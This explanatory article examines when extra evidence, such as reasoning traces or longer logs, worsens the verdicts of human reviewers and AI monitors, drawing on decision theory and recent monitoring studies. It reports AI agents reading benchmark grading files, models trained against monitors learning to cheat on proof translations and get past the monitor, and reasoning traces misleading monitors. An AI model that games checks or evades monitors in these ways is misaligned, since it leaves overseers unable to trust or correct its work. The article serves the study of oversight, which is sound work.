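# When More Evidence Makes an Overseer's Verdict Worse

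## What an overseer sees and how its verdict is scored

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges another's work and accepts, rejects or flags it. A reviewer is a human overseer, such as a programmer who reviews a colleague's code, and a monitor is an AI overseer, usually a language model that reads the record of what another AI system did. Overseers often judge better with more evidence. But in a number of experiments, on AI systems and on people, they made more mistakes about the same work after they received extra material, such as the worker's own explanation or a longer log.

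A user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software commands, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Local branches are on the user's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that the whole team may share. The agent lists the remote branches, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. An overseer must allow or block the command before it runs. In this example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the overseer is a classifier built to block the command because the request was vague, the deletion would irreversibly destroy work, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

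### The evidence channels and their authors

An evidence channel is one kind of material that an overseer can receive. The branch case offers at least these:

| Evidence channel | What it holds in the branch case | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The words "clean up old branches" and any earlier instructions | The user |
| Action record | The command that listed the branches and the command that would delete them | The agent composed the commands; the software around it logged them |
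| Reasoning trace | The agent's account of why these branches are old and why it may delete them | The agent |
| Tool results | The list of branch names that came back from the server | The programs the agent called, and the authors of any file or web page those programs returned |
| Screenshots | The project's page with its branches | The software that draws the screen, filled with text from anyone who can post there |
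| Whole session | Everything above in order, possibly hours of it | All of them |

The last column matters because the agent wrote much of the evidence used to judge it. A reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) is the text in which an agent sets out its thinking or its account of the steps it took. It may be true and useful, but it may also leave things out, and an agent that has misread its instructions will probably give a sincere account based on that misreading. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call a trace that recounts checks and verifications "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". Some companies that sell access to models return the reasoning encrypted, so sometimes there is no trace to read.

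The action record, the log of what the agent did, also has gaps, which Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues describe in *AgentSpy* (2026). It records nothing smaller than a single action, so if the agent runs a script, the log shows the command but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted. They propose monitoring the operating system, where every program started and every file opened leaves a trace, whatever the agent reports. They then examined tasks on which the agent had passed the outcome tests in all three of its runs. In 18% of these, the agent had also done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the benchmark's grading files. An overseer who saw only the finished work and the test results would have had no reason to object.

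Leaving a channel out can also remove evidence the overseer needs. In the branch case, an overseer without the tool results cannot tell whether the agent took a branch name from the server's list or made it up.

### Catch rate, false alarms and informedness

Call an item flawed if the overseer ought to reject it and sound if the overseer ought to accept it. The catch rate, $H$, is the share of flawed items that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Informedness is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate:

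$$J = H - F$$

An overseer that flags flawed and sound items equally often has an informedness of zero, however many flaws it catches. A perfect overseer scores 1. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, explains the measure through betting. At fair odds, a gambler who guesses breaks even in the long run, and informedness measures the advantage of a gambler who knows something.

Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 items, 500 flawed and 500 sound. On the original evidence it catches 80% of the flawed items, which is 400, and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, which is 50. It judges 400 + 450 = 850 items correctly. With another evidence channel, the catch rate rises to 90%, or 450 items, but the false-alarm rate rises to 40%, so the overseer flags 200 sound items and passes 300. Correct verdicts fall to 450 + 300 = 750, and informedness falls from 0.70 to 0.50. A team that counted only the flaws caught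 would report 50 more and call the new channel a success, overlooking 150 additional false alarms.

Even here, the extra evidence is worth having if a missed flaw is more than three times as harmful as a false alarm. The ratio may be higher than that for a command that could wipe out a colleague's month of work. By default, "worse" therefore means fewer correct verdicts, but anyone who knows how harmful each kind of error is should weight them accordingly.

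Accuracy also depends on the share of flawed items, which can make it misleading. With the same two pairs of rates as in the example, if 900 of the 1,000 items are flawed, the added channel raises the number of correct verdicts from 810 to 870. If only 50 are flawed, it cuts the number from 895 to 615, while an overseer that accepted everything unread would get 950 right. In both cases, informedness is 0.70 without the channel and 0.50 with it, and it is zero for the overseer that accepts everything. Powers complains more generally that a less informed system can look better on accuracy, and on catch rate too.

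Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of sound items accepted. It equals $(1 + J)/2$, so it carries the same information, but the numbers look better. In one test in Xu's *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language-model monitors looked for leaked personal data and averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. A balanced accuracy of 60.9% corresponds to an informedness of about 0.22.

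### Sensitivity and criterion

Informedness shows that verdicts got worse without showing why. For that, researchers borrow two measures from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first applied to perception. The theory supposes that each item gives the overseer some amount of "sign of trouble". Flawed items give more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

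$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes roughly 1. A d′ of zero means the overseer cannot tell flawed from sound.

The sign of c is easy to misread. When rejecting counts as the "yes" response, an overseer with a positive c needs strong signs of trouble before it rejects, while one with a negative c rejects readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models should act, calls a positive c conservative, in the statistician's sense of slow to say yes. A safety engineer would probably call the overseer with a negative c conservative. "Sensitivity" is also ambiguous, because in medicine and machine learning it often means the catch rate.

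In the example, sensitivity (d′) falls from 2.12 to 1.53 and the criterion (c) moves from +0.22 to −0.51. The overseer becomes worse at telling the two groups apart and also more ready to reject. If only the criterion had moved, the overseer would still have judged about 825 items correctly, so most of the loss comes from the drop in sensitivity.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe the limits of these measures in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). Informedness, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, does not fully separate ability from bias, so it can change when only the threshold moves. d′ separates them only if both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and they consider the equal spread especially doubtful. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 also makes $z$ infinite. They report that the most common correction changes only these extreme rates, replacing a count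 of zero with half an item and subtracting half an item from a full count. Another, the log-linear correction, adds half an item to each count and one to each total before dividing, and may work better. With either correction, the d′ for a perfect catch rate depends partly on the size of the test.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task and gives the standard rule for setting the threshold. The overseer should reject an item when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one. β\* is the ratio of sound to flawed items, multiplied by the ratio of how much depends on judging a sound item correctly to how much depends on judging a flawed one correctly. With equal stakes and 50 flawed items in 1,000, β\* is 19. Over-reliance then means using a threshold that is too lenient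 for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means using one that is too strict.

### Three ways for a verdict to worsen

Extra evidence can make an overseer more inclined to accept, suspicious of everything, or less able to tell what is flawed from what is sound. The invented figures below use the same starting overseer and the same even split of 500 and 500 as before.

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Correct out of 1,000 | Informedness | d′ | c |
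|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 80% | 10% | 850 | 0.70 | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| Talked into accepting | 60% | 3% | 785 | 0.57 | 2.13 | +0.81 |
| Suspicious of everything | 97% | 40% | 785 | 0.57 | 2.13 | −0.81 |
| Less able to tell the two apart | 72% | 15% | 785 | 0.57 | 1.62 | +0.23 |
| The 1,000-item example | 90% | 40% | 750 | 0.50 | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The three failures have the same accuracy and the same informedness, so an operator who saw only those columns could not choose a remedy. If the criterion has shifted, the operator can try to reset it by changing the instructions or the threshold. If sensitivity has dropped, resetting the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and the overseer needs better evidence or more skill.

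The categories are harder to separate in practice. A persuasive explanation might make flawed work look good without changing how sound work looks. The catch rate then falls while the false-alarm rate stays the same, and the formulas count part of the damage as lost sensitivity, even though it is still natural to say that the overseer was talked into accepting flawed work. It is best to look at both raw rates before relying on d′ and c to identify the cause.

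Suspicion gets less attention than gullibility, but Chen and colleagues found it when they tested five language models as monitors. When the monitors were given a detailed trace instead of none, with the supporting evidence not labelled by the option it described, pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The monitors caught nearly every planted error either way, but false alarms on sound work rose from 39% to 60%. Informedness fell from about 0.60 to 0.40, and c went from −0.94 to −1.59. The study reports that sensitivity held up, with d′ at 2.42 before and 2.66 after. That is plausible but less certain than the change in false alarms, because the catch rate had reached 100% and the 2.66 therefore depends on the log-linear correction.

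### What a fair test holds fixed

Such a result is informative only if the overseer judges the same items with more and with less evidence. Agents may well write longer traces on harder tasks, so comparing items that have long traces with items that have short ones could make long traces look harmful even if no overseer read them.

To deal with this, Chen and colleagues built 19 small tasks from restaurant reviews. In each, an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements. One version of the recommendation is right and the other breaks exactly one requirement, and the monitor can always see the review that exposes the error. Within a version, the recommendation and the reviews stay fixed, while the trace varies over four levels of detail and the labels that tie each review to its restaurant also vary. Five models, three runs each, gave 4,560 judgments. If a monitor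 accepts a recommendation without the trace but rejects it with the trace, it has reacted to the display or to chance, which is why the runs were repeated. Having a right and a wrong version of every task is just as important, because a monitor that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of flawed items. Such tight control makes the study narrow, with only 19 tasks in one domain and no hidden errors.

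The simplest test of this kind is an ablation, which removes one evidence channel and leaves everything else the same. The removal may not help. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares monitors given only a model's actions, only its reasoning, or all its messages. (A looped model runs its input through the same layers several times.) Monitors given only the actions did much worse. In several examples, the reasoning spelled out how the final answer was connected to a cue in the prompt but the answer itself did not, so a monitor without the reasoning lacked that evidence.

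### Too much evidence, or too many verdicts

An overseer can be overloaded in two ways. It may have to give too many verdicts in a day, even if each would be easy alone, or it may get more material for a single verdict than it can use.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. The percentage alone does not prove fatigue, since 93% would be about right if 93% of the actions were sound. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence because it followed the same 400 reviewers over time, through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's history, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval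 of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, which counts against reviewers becoming more lenient in general. But the code under review varied, and the agents received updates during those months. The study also has no measure of code quality, so it cannot give a catch rate. Habituation and some amount of earned trust are both reasonable explanations for the rise in approvals.

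Older research on factory inspection found that inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in criterion, so remedies for a loss of sensitivity would not work. It is unsettled whether the same holds for people who approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, proposes only as a hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as a session's requests accumulate.

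Fewer prompts or a rota of reviewers might help with that, but neither would help an overseer whose one verdict depends on a few lines scattered through a very long session. Sun, Yan and colleagues study this problem in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). In one of their examples, which resembles the branch case, an agent tidying up after a session makes a choice that risks deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitor has to find that choice among the routine steps, along with the passages that show why it matters. Sun and colleagues split sessions into small units, each a paragraph of the agent's prose or a tool call with its result, then grouped the units by task and linked each to its source. Across eight models, monitors that read this organised version were in most settings better than monitors given the original record at identifying the decisions a user should check and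 locating the evidence for them.

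## Theory: why free evidence cannot hurt an ideal judge but can hurt a real one

Sun and colleagues made their organised sessions from the original records, so an ideal judge would have gained nothing from them. It would already have found every relevant line in the raw log, however long the log was. The statisticians David Blackwell and I. J. Good each proved a version of the general result that free evidence never lowers an ideal judge's expected success. If extra evidence does make an overseer worse, one of the conditions of the proof must have failed, and the remedy depends on which one.

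### The theorem and its proof

Good published his version in a three-page note in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through it step by step. A judge has to choose an act, such as accepting or rejecting a piece of work, without knowing which of several hypotheses is true, such as "flawed" or "sound". Let $P(H_i)$ be the judge's probability for hypothesis $i$, and let $u_{ij}$ be the utility of act $j$ if that hypothesis is true, meaning how good the result would be. With no further evidence, the judge picks the act with the highest expected utility and can expect

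$$V_0 = \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

Now let the judge first make an observation that costs nothing and has possible outcomes $E_1, E_2, \ldots, E_t$. The judge will choose the best act for whichever outcome occurs, so it can expect

$$V_1 = \sum_k \max_j f(j,k), \qquad f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

Here $f(j,k)$ is what act $j$ contributes in the cases where outcome $k$ occurs. Exactly one outcome occurs each time, so adding up $f(j,k)$ over all the outcomes gives the expected utility of act $j$ without the observation. Therefore

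$$V_1 = \sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k) = V_0$$

The judge must use one act for every outcome on the right, but may choose a different act for each outcome on the left. It may still choose the same act every time on the left, which amounts to ignoring the evidence, so the maximum there cannot be lower. The gain is zero if a single act is best whatever the outcome, and positive otherwise.

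Good also answered the objection that his proof seems to show only that a judge should gather new evidence, not that it should use evidence it already holds. He replied that consulting one's own records is itself an observation, so the same proof covers it. The proof therefore also applies to an overseer that has a log but hasn't opened it.

Blackwell studied the broader question of when one source of evidence is better than another for every possible decision. In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), an "experiment" is any source whose results have known probabilities under each hypothesis. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a judge who has it can match any expected losses attainable with the other. Blackwell proved that the first experiment is more informative if someone with its result could imitate the second's, using a random procedure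 that does not depend on which hypothesis is true. Two evidence channels together are therefore always at least as informative as either one alone, because the judge can imitate having one by ignoring the other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that the converse also holds. It also showed that with only two hypotheses, such as flawed and sound, one source is more informative exactly when it allows at least as high a catch rate at every false-alarm rate.

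The guarantee covers adding a channel but not replacing one with another. Suppose one check catches 80% of flaws with 10% false alarms and another catches 99% with 50%. Neither is more informative in Blackwell's sense, and which is better depends on how much worse a missed flaw is than a false alarm. However, a summary written from the log alone can never be more useful to an ideal judge than the log itself, because the judge could write the same summary from the log.

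### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes a judge that knows how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that observing evidence, such as reading the log, requires no money or effort and does not affect whether the work is flawed.

Good's theorem is also limited to the gain a judge expects by her own probabilities, which may differ from her actual gain. Torsell finds two arguments, one about each kind of gain, in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who anticipated Good. Both concern someone who bets repeatedly on an event, with more or less evidence about it. The first assumes that the bettor's probabilities equal the real frequencies, and shows that more evidence then brings at least as large an actual gain. The second drops that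 assumption and shows only that the gain the bettor expects is at least as large. Whoever employs an overseer wants the guarantee about actual gain, and gets it only if the overseer's probabilities are right.

Philosophers have found further gaps in Good's theorem. *Can free evidence be bad* considers judges who have no exact probabilities, such as a reviewer who puts the chance of a flaw somewhere between 10% and 40%. Under the plausible decision theories for such judges, the theorem does not hold in general, although this result depends on a disputed view of how they should plan a sequence of choices. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's presuppositions. The bigger worries for overseers, though, are probably wrong probabilities, limited attention and changes in the behaviour of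 whoever they are observing.

### Evidence with the wrong weight

Suppose 10% of items are flawed and an overseer has one automatic check, which fires on 80% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones. The overseer flags an item when the probability of a flaw is above 30%. A missed flaw counts as 7 points of harm and a false alarm as 3, which makes 30% the right threshold.

Of 1,000 items, the check fires on 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. The probability of a flaw is 80/170, or 47%, when the check fires and 20/830, or 2.4%, when it doesn't. The overseer therefore flags an item exactly when the check fires. It misses 20 flaws and raises 90 false alarms, for a total penalty of 20 × 7 + 90 × 3 = 410 points.

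Then the overseer starts to receive a reassuring text with 90% of items, perhaps a paragraph in which the worker explains how carefully it did the job. The rate is the same for flawed and sound items, whether or not the check fires, so the text is worthless as evidence and an ideal judge would ignore it.

But suppose the overseer believes that the text accompanies 90% of sound items and only 9% of flawed ones. When the check fires and the text is there, it works out the odds of a flaw as

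$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.80}{0.10} \times \frac{0.09}{0.90} \approx 0.089$$

This is a probability of about 8%, below the threshold, so the overseer accepts the item. If the check fires and the text is missing, the last factor becomes 0.91/0.10 and the probability is 89%, so the overseer flags the item. If the check does not fire, the probability is at most 18%, so the overseer now flags an item only when the check fires *and* the text is missing. This means it flags 80% × 10% = 8% of flawed items and 10% × 10% = 1% of sound ones.

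| What the overseer does | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness | Correct out of 1,000 | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the check alone, or ignores the text | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 890 | 410 |
| Takes the text as a good sign | 8% | 1% | 0.07 | 899 | 671 |
| Takes the text as a very bad sign | 90% | 90% | 0 | 180 | 2,500 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 900 | 700 |

Correct verdicts rise slightly in the second row, from 890 to 899, because flaws are rare. But when errors are weighted by harm, the text makes the overseer much worse.

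The overseer would not notice that its verdicts had become worse, because by its own probabilities it should now catch 73% of flaws (0.80 × 0.91), and its loss should fall from 410 points to about 217. Good's theorem holds for that calculation. The actual loss is 671 points, which only a test on items whose flaws are already known would reveal.

The belief doesn't have to be as far off as 9%. With any figure below about 43%, the text still pulls the probability under the threshold, so the verdicts are the same. The third row shows the opposite mistake, made by an overseer who thinks the text accompanies 90% of flawed items but only 5% of sound ones. This overseer flags every item that comes with the text and no others. Chen and colleagues' monitors also erred towards suspicion after reading a detailed trace, though far less drastically.

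### Ideal and real readers of reasoning

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out how ideal and real judges differ when the judge is a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. In their model, the agent receives a prompt $X$, writes a reasoning trace $Z$ and produces an output $O$. A label $Y$ records whether the output has the property the monitor looks for, such as containing code that cheats its tests. The monitor sees the prompt and the trace but not the output, and must predict the label.

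Their ideal monitor knows exactly how likely the agent is to produce each output after a given prompt and trace, and how to label each output. Let $\delta$ be its accuracy with the trace minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that has only the prompt. Then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$$

The left-hand side restates the free-evidence result, with accuracy as the utility. On the right, $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the prompt. If a trace carries 0.005 nats of such information (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), even an ideal monitor can gain at most 10 percentage points of accuracy from it. This limit is useful only when the trace adds little information about the label. A yes-or-no label can carry up to 0.69 nats, and at that value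 the limit is above 100 points.

A trace can be informative about the output without being informative about the label. For example, reading it might reveal which programming language the agent will use but not whether the program will cheat. Anwar and colleagues prove that the information a trace carries about the output is exactly the sum of what it reveals about the label, $I(Y;Z \mid X)$, and what it reveals about the output beyond the label, $I(O;Z \mid X,Y)$. Only the first part helps the monitor, so a trace must carry information about the output to be useful, but carrying such information does not guarantee that it is useful.

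A real monitor has to make do with approximations. It has some idea $q$ of which outputs follow from a trace, in place of the agent's true probabilities $\pi$, and some way $v$ of labelling an output, in place of the correct labelling $g$. Anwar and colleagues prove that its accuracy differs from the ideal monitor's by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where

$$\varepsilon \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(O \mid X,Z)\,\|\,q(O \mid X,Z))\big]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g(Y \mid X,O)\,\|\,v(Y \mid X,O))\big]}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

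KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The information gap is large if the monitor misunderstands what the agent's reasoning leads to. The elicitation error is large if the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what the output was.

Together, the two results imply that a real monitor with the trace beats an ideal one with only the prompt by at least $\delta - \sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. This bound can be negative, especially when $\delta$ is small, so the results don't rule out that a trace can do harm. The bound is a worst case, so it does not predict that any particular monitor will get worse.

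The overseer who trusted the reassuring text had an information gap, because it was wrong about what sort of work came with such text. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are not good at hiding messages in their reasoning. They count falling for misleading rationalisations as elicitation error. Modelling the agent more closely narrows the information gap, and using the agent's own model as the monitor closes it. Reducing elicitation error takes a more capable monitor, more computing time per verdict or better instructions. A copy of the agent may well share its blind spots, so closing the information gap could still leave a lot of elicitation error.

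The label $Y$ depends only on the prompt $X$ and the output $O$, so the reasoning $Z$ gives an ideal judge who sees both no further information about $Y$. Many overseers are in roughly this position, such as code reviewers, who can see the code. Any reason to show them the trace must therefore come from outside this theoretical model, and there are at least two possible reasons. First, a flaw may be easier to find in the reasoning than in the output, as Anwar and colleagues concede. An ideal judge has unlimited time to work out what a thousand lines of code will do, but a real one may need a trace that mentions the shortcut. Second, the overseer may want to know about the process rather than the output, as in the study of looped models, where the question was whether a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer.

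### Attention as a cost

Reading always takes effort, even when the material is free. If that effort falls on the person who hands over the evidence, we only need to adjust the theorem slightly, by subtracting the effort from the benefit. The usual case is more awkward, because one party wants good verdicts and another has to do the reading.

In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) asked whether a well-meaning supplier of information should ever withhold some of it from such a reader. The supplier cares only about the quality of the decision, while the reader also cares about the effort and may ignore any part of what it receives. The paper proves that supplying everything is always best if and only if the decision involves a single issue. With several issues, withholding some information can lead the reader to pay more attention to the rest and decide better.

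A companion paper, *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020), has an example with a teacher and a student. The right answer to each exam question is "true" (1), "false" (−1) or "uncertain" (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks according to its squared distance from the right answer. The student weighs marks against the effort of attention, which equals $\kappa$ times the squared distance between beliefs before and after studying. Beliefs are the probabilities the student gives to the three possible right answers, and a higher $\kappa$ means the same change in beliefs takes more effort.

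Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and the answer is equally likely to be "false" (−1), "uncertain" (0) or "true" (+1). If the teacher makes everything available, the student's best plan is to learn only whether the answer leans true or false. The student is then two-thirds confident in "true" or "false" and one-third confident in "uncertain", so answers +2/3 or −2/3, with an average squared error of 2/9, or about 0.22. If the teacher instead reveals only whether the answer is "false", the student's best plan is to learn this with certainty. The student answers −1 if it is and +1/2 if it isn't, and the average squared error drops to 1/6, or about 0.17.

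The student could have made the same distinction using the full material, but preferred one that took less effort. By the student's own standards, which count effort, the full material is better, with a net benefit of 2/9 compared with 1/6 for the restricted version. Free access hurts the teacher, who sees only the marks. An employer who complains that reviewers skim is in the same position as the teacher.

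Surprisingly for oversight, withholding evidence never helps in this model when the overseer only has to separate flawed work from sound work, because there are two states and one issue. This might seem to imply that long logs can't make a simple yes-or-no verdict worse. An overseer who also has to decide how serious a flaw is, or which of several rules the work broke, has more than one issue to trade off.

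The model probably does not fit an overseer's situation. Its reader spends effort only on learning about the state of the world and can skip everything else effortlessly, whereas someone with a six-hour session log has to at least glance at a passage to know that it is irrelevant. Lipnowski and colleagues contrast their approach with a model by Bloedel and Segal (2021) in which deciphering the message itself takes effort, which seems closer to the overseer's problem. They also mention a study of juries by Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in which a judge decides which evidence the jurors may consider and the jurors then choose which of it to spend effort examining. In some of that study's examples, excluding evidence leads to fewer sentencing errors.

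### Evidence from an interested source

In oversight, much of the evidence comes from the party under judgment, which may want a particular verdict. A well-known example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this alone does not make the evidence dangerous for an ideal judge.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. A defendant with a "guilty" result then has a 50% chance of being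 guilty, which leaves the judge undecided, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that in a tie the judge does what the prosecutor prefers. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Yet the judge is no worse off. Without the investigation, always acquitting is right 70% of the time. With it, the judge correctly convicts the 30% who are guilty and correctly acquits four-sevenths of the 70% who are innocent, or 40% of all defendants, so the verdicts are still right 70% of the time. If a conviction counts as a flag, the catch rate rises from zero to 100% and the false-alarm rate from zero to 43%, so informedness rises from 0 to 0.57. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation, and the judge's accuracy is 30 points lower than it would be with a perfect one.

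The judge is protected by knowing which investigation the prosecutor chose, and so how often it points to guilt when the defendant is innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or hide the result. They show that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor may conceal results but can send only verifiable messages, because the judge draws the right conclusion from silence. A judge who wrongly believes that the investigation rarely implicates the innocent loses this protection, as in the example of the reassuring text. An overseer reading an agent's account of its own work seldom knows how often flawed work comes with an equally good account.

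### When being observed changes the work

The analysis so far treats the work as fixed. But if workers know what the overseer will see, they may work differently, and extra evidence can then hurt even an ideal judge. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that an employer who can base pay contracts on anything observable never loses by observing more. This is the best-known economic result on the question, and Prat recounts it in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). Economists also have several models in which employers who cannot fully commit to such contracts can lose by observing more.

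*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows how better information can weaken an employer's threats. An employer who sees only results can credibly threaten to end a contract after a bad one. If the employer can also easily find out what caused the result, it may prefer to renegotiate. A worker who foresees this has less to fear from a bad result, and so has a weaker incentive to avoid one.

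Prat's own model concerns experts who care about their reputation. His numerical example can be restated with an expert who must say whether a machine has a certain defect. Half of the machines have it, and half of the experts are skilled. A skilled expert always recognises the defect when it is there. When the defect is absent, or the expert is unskilled, the expert's impression is no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the experts, and each expert wants the employer to think they are skilled.

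If the employer learns only whether the advice turned out right, a success raises the probability that the expert is skilled from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for a failure, but 1/3 follows from his figures, and the argument is the same either way.) The expert does best by being right as often as possible, so they report their honest impression, and the advice is right 5/8 of the time.

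Now let the employer see the advice as well. If experts went on giving their honest impressions, the employer would come to these conclusions:

| Advice | Machine | Probability that the expert is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| "Defect" | Has the defect | 2/3 |
| "Defect" | Does not have it | 1/2 |
| "No defect" | Has the defect | 0 |
| "No defect" | Does not have it | 1/2 |

Saying "defect" is never worse for the expert's reputation and sometimes better, so every expert says it, whatever they think. The advice is then right only half the time and the employer learns nothing about who is skilled, so more evidence about the expert has left the employer worse off on both counts.

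The result depends on skilled experts being much better at recognising machines with the defect than machines without it. If they also recognised at least three-quarters of the machines without the defect, experts would still give honest advice and the employer would gain from seeing it. Prat points out that once the expert has given honest advice, the employer always benefits from looking at it, and benefits most in exactly the situations where it should have promised not to look. A policy of not looking therefore has to be binding before the expert gives advice. Prat cites as possible evidence a finding that American pension funds, whose investors question managers about their strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly go by yearly returns. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

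In Prat's model, letting an employer see how an expert's advice turned out is harmless. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that even this can do harm when one kind of error is much worse than the other. An expert whose reputation depends on being right will give whichever answer is most likely to be right. If a command has a 10% chance of destroying a colleague's work, an expert who wants a good record will say it is safe, because it probably is, even though the employer would rather have had a warning.

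The same problem can arise when workers are less calculating. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* describes how charities responded when the rating site Charity Navigator published how much each spent on overhead. The measure looked sensible to outsiders, and charities came to treat cutting overhead as a goal in itself, even where it kept them from hiring the right specialists. Donors had more information, but the charities were now doing their work less well.

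Training can put an AI agent in a similar position if the reward depends partly on the monitor's verdict. Anwar and colleagues tested this on several tasks. In one, a model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned a reward if the translation passed a syntax check. It could cheat by writing a trivial statement that passed the check but lost the original meaning. A monitor read the model's reasoning and judged whether it intended to cheat. The table gives averages over three training runs of the model Gemma-4-12B, at the start and end of training.

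| What the training rewarded | Monitor accuracy | Share of translations that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the syntax check | 73% → 17% | 6% → 83% |
| The same, plus a favourable verdict from the monitor | 68% → 2% | 6% → 98% |
| Both, plus reasoning that makes the output predictable | 65% → 51% | 5% → 18% |

An accuracy of 2% is far below chance because almost every translation was a cheat and the monitor passed nearly all of them. Most of the collapse happened even when the model got no reward for a favourable verdict, so observation cannot explain all of it. Rewarding a favourable verdict made the collapse worse. In the third row, an added reward based on the mutual information between reasoning and output kept the reasoning fairly informative, but the monitor still ended up less accurate than it began.

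The outcome also depended on the monitor. In a mathematics task, Anwar and colleagues tuned a different monitor's instructions so that it raised fewer false alarms, then rewarded the agent for that monitor's approval. In two of the three runs, the agent hardly cheated and solved more problems correctly than an agent trained without the monitor. In the third, the agent learned to get past the monitor and cheated nearly every time.

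## Experiments that show AI monitors the agent's reasoning

An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor even if nobody trained the agent to evade one. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small language model to behave in one way, without rewarding it for convincing a monitor. They then told it to do the opposite and checked whether a monitor noticed when it disobeyed.

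### Violations excused after reading the reasoning

The model was Llama 3 8B Instruct. Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many responses and the training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They then gave the model written principles that opposed whatever the training had rewarded. There were five settings:

| Setting | What the training rewarded | What the principles asked for |
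|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Complying with harmful requests | Considering the user's intent and the risks |
| Risky | Recommending the safe option | Recommending the risky option |
| Safe | Recommending the risky option | Recommending the safe option |
| Now | Recommending the delayed reward | Recommending the immediate reward |
| Later | Recommending the immediate reward | Recommending the delayed reward |

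The safe option guaranteed a middling result, while the risky one could turn out better or worse. The delayed reward was always larger than the immediate one.

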